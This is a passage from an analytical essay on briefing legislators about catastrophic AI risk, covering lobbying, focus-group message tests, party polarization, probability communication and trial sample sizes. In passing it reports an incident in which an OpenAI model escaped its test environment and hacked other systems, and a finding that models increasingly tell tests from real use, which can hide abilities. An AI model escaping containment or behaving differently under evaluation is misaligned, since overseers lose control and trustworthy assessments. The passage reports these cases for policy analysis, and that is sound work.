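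One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do about the problem, and she has since tried to bring up possible next steps earlier in her meetings. This fits the field experiments in which officials acted on information, since each of those offered them something they had the power to do.

ControlAI, or a similar group, could measure its effect without giving up much. It could invite a random half of the lawmakers it had not yet approached to a meeting and wait six months before inviting the rest. Suppose 2% of the lawmakers on the waiting list would sign anyway. If a quarter of those invited accepted and a third of those who accepted signed, the invitations would add about 8 percentage points, and the group would need about 135 lawmakers in each half to detect this reliably. The comparison would understate the effect if new supporters persuaded colleagues on the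 waiting list, but would still be much more informative than a running total of signatures.

### Message tests with American voters

Campaigners can also test arguments on the public before taking them to officials. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants took dial tests, turning a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a message. The firm's summary, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), names no sponsor and gives no sample sizes or scores.

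In the July round, the message was that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, were horrified.

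These focus groups are weak evidence that a real event is more convincing than a chief executive's warning, though the idea is plausible. Engagious also changed the script in other ways, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing and acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. The two rounds took place on different dates, and the firm did not randomly assign participants to the scripts.

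The result and García Martínez's experience are both compatible with the idea that a warning from company heads alone is not enough. She finds that a list of eminent signatories makes parliamentarians take the subject seriously, but her list includes scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as company heads. Some parliamentarians she has met suspect that executives talk up the dangers of AI to attract investment, and she answers them by pointing to the scientists and to employees who gave up valuable shares to speak out.

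In Engagious's first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If officials are similar, campaigners could win votes for such measures without changing anyone's mind about extinction, and researchers could not infer officials' beliefs about extinction from their votes.

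Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI and found that participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. The firm itself describes the script's arguments as weak, so this result doesn't show that the case for rapid AI development is unpersuasive. A fair test would use a script that supporters of rapid development consider strong.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

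American state legislators did not divide neatly by party when they first dealt with AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed them from late 2021 to early 2022, as a follow-up to the email experiment. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Differences appeared when the survey asked how to regulate:

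| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer less formal government oversight | 33% | 53% |

Another 8% of Republicans preferred to let the industry regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of building the government's own AI expertise.

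The parties' agreement on risks is less certain than their disagreement on regulation. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 25 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in how worried the parties were.

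Jacobson and colleagues also studied four debates over state laws and found that how a problem was defined often affected how legislators split. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, supporters argued for transparency instead. They dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias but kept one for public access to the data, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, legislators from both parties backed a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their interview videos. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race, though it passed.

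In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote after the insurance industry clashed with civil rights and consumer groups. A bill restricting facial recognition won more Republican support the following year. Six academics took part in its hearings, all in favour, while none had testified on the insurance bill. Their presence may have helped, and legislators from both parties said in the survey that they would listen to academics on specific AI issues. But the second bill also concerned the police and schools rather than private insurers, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of expert testimony.

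Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties have less room to cooperate as AI has become tied to issues that already divide them, lobbying has become better organized, and legislators have moved from notification rules to stricter ones. This decline is plausible, but a single survey can't show a trend, and the two pairs of cases changed in opposite ways. Illinois became more divided between 2019 and 2021, while the Colorado vote was less partisan in 2022 than in 2021. For later years, Jacobson and colleagues rely on other evidence, such as growing party differences in public opinion and changes in federal policy.

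Voting records are similarly mixed. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support bills that protected consumers, for instance from biased hiring software, but support for the other bills, many of which promoted economic development, did not divide clearly by party. In August 2025, Parinandi still considered the party differences slight. He thought some Democrats had grown more hesitant to regulate because they wanted to attract data centres to their states.

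García Martínez, too, expected party to matter more than it did. She reports that a parliamentarian's background in computing, interest in problems such as climate change, or seniority affected how a meeting went more than party did. This is one person's impression of people who had agreed to meet her, in a country with a different party system. It also doesn't show how the lawmakers would vote on a particular law.

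The American evidence suggests that a request for binding regulation may divide legislators even if a description of the risk does not. Similarly, Engagious found that conservative voters were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general. However, none of the four state laws concerned catastrophic risk, and when asked whether legislators saw AI as a massive risk, Parinandi said they were treating it as "a fairly normal policy problem". He attributed this to the influence of large technology companies, which see AI mainly as an opportunity for profit.

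## Fitting an AI risk argument into a short briefing

A briefing meant to convince lawmakers that AI is more than a normal policy problem has to convey a forecast built from several uncertain claims. Whether it can do that in a page or two depends partly on how officials interpret uncertainty. Two experiments have tested how they do so, one with climate forecasts and the other with military decisions.

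### Climate forecasts at the Paris conference

*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 217 policymakers at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. Participants first estimated how likely the world was to warm by less than 2°C, by 2–3°C, by 3–4°C or by more than 4°C by 2100 if countries kept their pledges. The interviewers then described one possible path for emissions after 2030, showed what 30 climate models predicted for that path, and asked for the four probabilities again.

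The team randomly varied the chart. Everyone saw a box covering the middle 90% of the models' predictions, with a line at the average. A third of participants saw only this, a third also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and the rest also saw a dot for every model.

After seeing the forecasts, 61% of participants moved towards them, 19% adopted them almost exactly and 18% repeated their first answers. On average, the second answers stayed closer to the first answers than to the forecasts. Bosetti and colleagues consider this too cautious because they think anyone without inside knowledge of climate models should have repeated the forecast. That standard is demanding, because if all 30 models share a flaw, their spread understates the real uncertainty and an official would be right to be cautious. Also, only the second question specified emissions after 2030, and the team acknowledges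 that some participants may have kept thinking about the emissions they expected.

Showing every model seemed to make participants more likely to move towards the forecast for a given temperature range. The increase was 12 to 19 percentage points if, as seems likely, the reported coefficients are differences in probability. But the effect was significant on only one of the team's four measures of movement, and the chart made no difference to 113 business students who took part in a similar exercise. It is safer to conclude only that showing disagreement did no visible harm. Policymakers rated the three charts about equally credible, at 4.5 to 4.8 out of 7.

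Readers may also struggle with a brief that relies on several probabilities. The four temperature ranges cover every possibility and don't overlap, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but only 18% of participants gave first answers that added up correctly. The form may have contributed to the errors by asking people to mark each probability on a separate scale.

### Words or numbers

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether officials respond differently to a probability stated in words than to the same probability stated as a number. The 407 participants were attending advanced courses at two American military colleges. Most were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilian officials. More than 95% of those invited took part, so the results don't depend on a few unusually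 willing volunteers.

In one scenario, the Islamic State group was holding three American hostages. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a particular compound and that, if they were, a special forces raid was "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% in place of those words. All the officials then rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

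The first group of 208 officials also read about a drone strike and about aid to local forces. Across all three scenarios, numbers lowered support for action by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, but they lowered it by 0.92 points for the version of the raid described above. The second group of 199 read only that version. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and their average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Both differences are nearly half a standard deviation. The effect on the raid is fairly well supported, but the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious in general is weaker. In a parallel experiment with 1,458 members of the public, numbers lowered support in all three scenarios.

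Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials were weighing risks more carefully or were reluctant to act on numbers. The scenario suggests another explanation. An official who has the numbers can multiply 65% by 80% and see that the raid has only a 52% chance of success, which sounds worse than "likely" followed by "very likely."

The words and numbers may also have meant different things to officials. The team divided the probability scale into seven equal parts, so "unlikely", its description of the chance that the raid would harm civilians, became 35%. An earlier review that the team cites found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Officials who read the number may have thought harm to civilians was about twice as likely as officials who read the word did, although a scale printed below the words would have reduced the difference.

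Misunderstandings of this kind have affected real decisions. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 plan to invade Cuba about a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

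Writers who prefer to express uncertainty in words can at least choose those words according to how readers understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues found that people understood vocabularies built this way better than the official ones used by the UN's climate panel and by American and British intelligence bodies (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, 2017).

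Using numbers can make the writer of a brief less accurate. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials to judge 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages scored 14% worse on accuracy than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The difference was not significant among the more accurate half of participants. The problem may be easy to reduce. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved the judgments of national security officials. Still, a campaigner who puts percentages in a brief should ask somebody else to check them.

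### An argument in four steps

The case for acting on AI risk is a longer chain than the case for the raid. A simple version has four steps:

1. AI systems keep becoming more capable, until they could do enormous damage if nobody controlled them.
2. The methods that developers use to control these systems fail.
3. Competition weakens caution, so companies or governments use the systems anyway.
4. A given measure, such as compulsory testing before release, would greatly reduce the danger.

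Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.41$$

Someone who finds every step convincing should therefore think it more likely than not that at least one of them is false.

The first three steps describe how the danger would arise, and together they have a probability of 51%. The fourth is about the remedy, so the 41% for all four is not the probability of a catastrophe. The other 59% is not the probability of safety either, because AI could cause great harm in other ways, for example by helping someone make a weapon, and the measure might reduce that harm too.

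The phrase "if the earlier ones are" also matters, because the figure for the third step is the chance that competition weakens caution when AI is already powerful and known to be hard to control. That chance could be lower than it is today, because visible failures might frighten companies into slowing down, or higher, because winning the race would be worth more.

Small differences in the probability given to each step lead to large differences in the conclusion. If an official gives each of the four steps 90%, the overall probability is 66%, and at 70% each it is 24%. If the official gives three of the steps 80% but the second only 30%, it is 15%. This may be one reason why well-informed people give such different estimates of the overall risk.

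Dividing an argument into more steps can also make it look weaker than it is. Eight steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 17%. But if the eight are the original four steps, each split in two, then each half should have a probability of about 89%, and the combined probability is still 41%. A sceptic who splits steps without raising their probabilities makes an arithmetic mistake.

Even with a correct probability, an official needs a rough idea of the measure's cost to decide whether to support it. Suppose the measure prevents a loss of 100 units if all four steps hold. The expected benefit is 41 units for the believer, who puts the chance of all four holding at 41%, and 15 units for the doubter, who puts it at 15%. Both should support the measure if it costs 10 units, but only the believer should if it costs 30.

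### What a single page loses

A page that keeps only the conclusion might read, "Advanced AI may escape human control, so the government should require testing before release." An official can't tell whether the writer thinks loss of control is 41% or 95% likely, and "may" would be true even at 1%. Without the reasoning, officials can judge only whether the sender seems trustworthy, and those who disagree can't tell which step they dispute, so there is little to discuss.

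A page that keeps only an expert statement gives better grounds for concern, because eminent scientists wouldn't all sign a warning without good reason. But a statement that extinction risk should be a global priority mostly supports the first three steps. Its signatories may disagree about testing before release, or think it useless. An opponent can also name distinguished experts who think the risk is remote, and the page gives the official no reasons for choosing between the two groups.

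The third option is a recent incident, such as the Hugging Face hack that Engagious described to its focus groups. An incident is concrete and hard to dismiss as speculation, and it mainly supports the second step. If it raised that step from 80% to 95%, the overall result would rise from 41% to 49%. The gain is real but much smaller than a frightening story may suggest, because the incident is little evidence of how capable future systems will be or whether the proposed measure would work. An official could also draw the opposite lesson if people brought the incident under control without lasting harm.

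A page holds 400 to 500 words, which is room for more than any of these. In sixty words on each step of the argument, the writer could give the claim, the best evidence for it and the main reason to doubt it. That would leave about half the page for the proposed measure, its cost and a contact. The writer would have to leave out the history of the debate, most examples and nearly all technical detail, but an official could still see how the argument works and where it might fail.

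### How two documents from 2026 shorten the argument

Two recent documents for policymakers show different ways of handling the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is an eight-page briefing book linked to a joint project with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The other is the three-page executive summary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce. Neither document sets out to argue for the four steps, but most of the material for them is there:

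| Step | Briefing book | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities keep growing | Systems are improving rapidly, but people disagree about where this will lead | Trends fit continued improvement, but progress by 2030 could stall, continue or speed up |
| Control methods fail | Some analysts expect systems far more capable than people, which may not be controllable | Current systems can't escape control, but they are improving in relevant ways |
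| Competition weakens caution | Not covered | The pace of development can create pressure to put speed before managing risks |
| A measure would help | Six recommendations, plus investment in government expertise | Describes safeguards and their limits, but recommends no policies |

Neither document gives a probability for any of the steps. The briefing book's case for the second step is two sentences long and hedged with "some analysts", "may", "may not" and "could". After reading it, one official might reasonably put the risk at 1% and another at 50%.

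Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim save space in their briefing book mainly by not choosing between forecasts. They describe three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it could lead to superintelligence, and that it is a powerful but normal technology. They recommend measures meant to make sense under all three, such as better testing, early-warning indicators and preparation for failures. An official can support these measures without accepting any particular chain of reasoning.

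This is a sensible way to deal with disagreement, but it favours modest measures. The booklet says that people who expect superintelligence might want a "revolutionary regulatory approach", but it can't recommend one, because its recommendations have to suit all three views and a measure that makes sense only if superintelligence is coming doesn't. To judge whether such a measure is justified, an official needs to know how likely that view is to be right, and the booklet gives no estimate.

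It does offer five questions for officials to ask anyone proposing a policy. One is what evidence would change that person's mind, and another is whether that evidence is likely to arrive before it is too late to act. The questions are short and would help an official find the weak step in someone else's argument.

Bengio and colleagues keep more of the evidence but less of the argument. Loss of control is one of eight risks in their summary and gets a single paragraph. That paragraph includes the useful finding that AI models have become more likely to tell tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. The summary mentions pressure for speed later, in a passage on managing risks in general, and doesn't connect it to loss of control. A careful reader could work out the first three steps of the argument from the summary, but someone busy probably wouldn't notice that they belong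 together.

The summary also shows how quickly a brief on AI can go out of date. Its statement that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not account for the incidents of summer 2026. Anyone quoting it to an official now should mention the December 2025 cutoff, whether or not the incidents would have changed the assessment.

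Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no policies in their report, and representatives nominated by more than 30 governments and international organizations advised on it. This probably makes the report easier for officials of different parties and countries to trust. But without recommendations, an official who is worried after reading the summary has nothing specific to do next.

### Which earlier findings carry over

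The findings most likely to apply to AI are those that depend least on the subject. Legislators' offices ignore most unsolicited email on any subject, so a page on AI risk will go unread about as often as a page on childhood adversity. Officials who respond weakly to the scale of a programme's impact will probably respond weakly to the scale of a risk, and comparisons or worked calculations may help them here too. If a new rule needs continuing work, someone in government will have to be responsible for that work.

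The finding that briefs mainly help people form opinions is harder to apply. About half of the readers in the 2012 trial had no view on the evidence for bio-fortification, which left room for a gain of 27 percentage points. If only 15% of legislators have no view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, a brief can't raise the share with an opinion by more than 15 points. The share without a view may have shrunk after the incidents of summer 2026. Most of the voters in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, but officials probably follow such news more closely. Nobody seems to have measured how many officials still answer "don't know".

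The experiments on updating apply least well to briefings on AI risk, because AI risk has no single effect size to put into the updating rule. A brief can report measurements relevant to one step of the argument, such as the finding in Bengio and colleagues' summary that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition. That figure is evidence about capabilities, but it can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe without the rest of the argument.

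Experts also disagree about AI far more than they did about the findings that Lee presented to American officials. The Paris experiment is a closer parallel, since the 30 climate models produced different results and policymakers still found them credible. This is some reason to show the range of expert estimates instead of only an average. But the climate models all calculated the same quantity from the same emissions, while AI experts who put the risk at 5% and at 50% may be imagining different technologies, policies and time periods.

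The largest difference may be in what officials can do. A mayor who heard about reminder letters could send them the next month. Most of the briefing book's recommendations set a direction for policy but don't include a draft law, budget or deadline. The main exception is the suggestion that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, lead much of the work on the most capable systems. An individual legislator can still ask a minister a question, support an amendment or call for a hearing, and the field experiments suggest that a brief should include a request for this kind of action. But these actions are only indirectly related to reducing the risk, so getting legislators to take them would provide little evidence about the fourth step.

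### Simplifying without misleading

There is a strong case for simplifying, because an argument has no effect if nobody reads it. Officials deal with dozens of subjects and don't need to follow the technical debate about AI any more than they need to understand vaccine chemistry to fund a vaccination programme. Leaving something out isn't dishonest in itself, and a reasonable test is whether the official would feel misled on learning of the omission. Few would mind that a briefing didn't describe how AI models work, but many would mind discovering that the writer had presented the argument as settled while privately giving it a 41% chance of being right.

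Overstating the case is also risky for a group that wants to brief the same officials again. Suppose it makes ten claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. If it presents them all as certain, officials will on average catch it in two mistakes. If it says that each is about 80% likely, officials will expect about two to be wrong. García Martínez, drawing on ControlAI's meetings, advises campaigners to be open about how certain they are, since in Parliament "confidence is cheap and often suspect".

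Openness might, however, reduce support for AI regulation, since numbers made officials less willing to back the hostage raid and more willing to wait. Numbers may encourage delay if officials see regulation as the risky step, but they may increase support for it if officials think releasing an untested system is riskier. Friedman and colleagues' scenarios were all about using or supporting force, so they can't show which would happen.

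Another objection is that a figure such as 80% looks more scientific than it is. Friedman and colleagues found no sign that numbers made officials more willing to act, which is the most obvious harm false precision could do. But in both versions of their raid scenario, they stressed that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. A brief with the same figures and no such warning might mislead. It would be better to give a range, name the person whose judgment it is, and briefly explain where it comes from.

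How much of the argument a page needs also depends on the policy being proposed. A legislator can support compulsory reporting of AI incidents because incidents have happened, without accepting the other steps, so a page about one incident would not mislead and would probably be enough. A ban on superintelligent AI would mean giving up far more, and the case for it relies on every step. A page that used one incident to argue for a ban would leave out most of what an official would need to know.

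### How large a trial would have to be

Researchers could test these choices directly by giving some legislators a one-page brief on AI risk and others a placebo brief, then asking both groups for their estimates. With two groups of equal size, the minimum detectable effect in standard deviations is roughly

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% threshold for significance (1.96) with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (0.84).

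The British House of Commons has 650 members. If all of them took part, each group would have 325 people and the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.22. If one in five took part (130 members), it would be about 0.49. Even 130 may be optimistic, given how few state legislators answered Jacobson and colleagues' survey.

The table converts these figures to more familiar units, assuming that legislators' estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and that half of the placebo group has an opinion. The middle row covers a fifth of the roughly 1,700 members of the British legislatures that ControlAI approached.

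| Legislators taking part | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) | Change in average risk estimate (points) | Change in share with an opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 0.22 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 340 | 0.30 | 7.6 | 15 |
| 130 | 0.49 | 12.3 | 25 |

A trial with 130 legislators could barely detect a gain in opinion formation as large as the largest one in the 2012 trial. It would usually fail to detect an 8-point rise in the average risk estimate, which is how much the incident in the four-step example should raise a careful reader's estimate.

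Asking participants for estimates both before and after they read the briefing would let the study detect smaller effects. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first reduces the minimum detectable effect with 130 people from 0.49 to about 0.35 standard deviations.

Comparing versions of the brief would require more participants. If the 130 legislators were divided equally between a conclusion, an expert statement, an incident and the full four steps, the smallest detectable difference between any two versions would be about 0.7 standard deviations. With all 650 members of the House of Commons, it would be about 0.31. The actual differences may well be smaller, because the versions would share a subject and a sender. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would require nearly 1,600 people for each version, more than twice the membership of the House.
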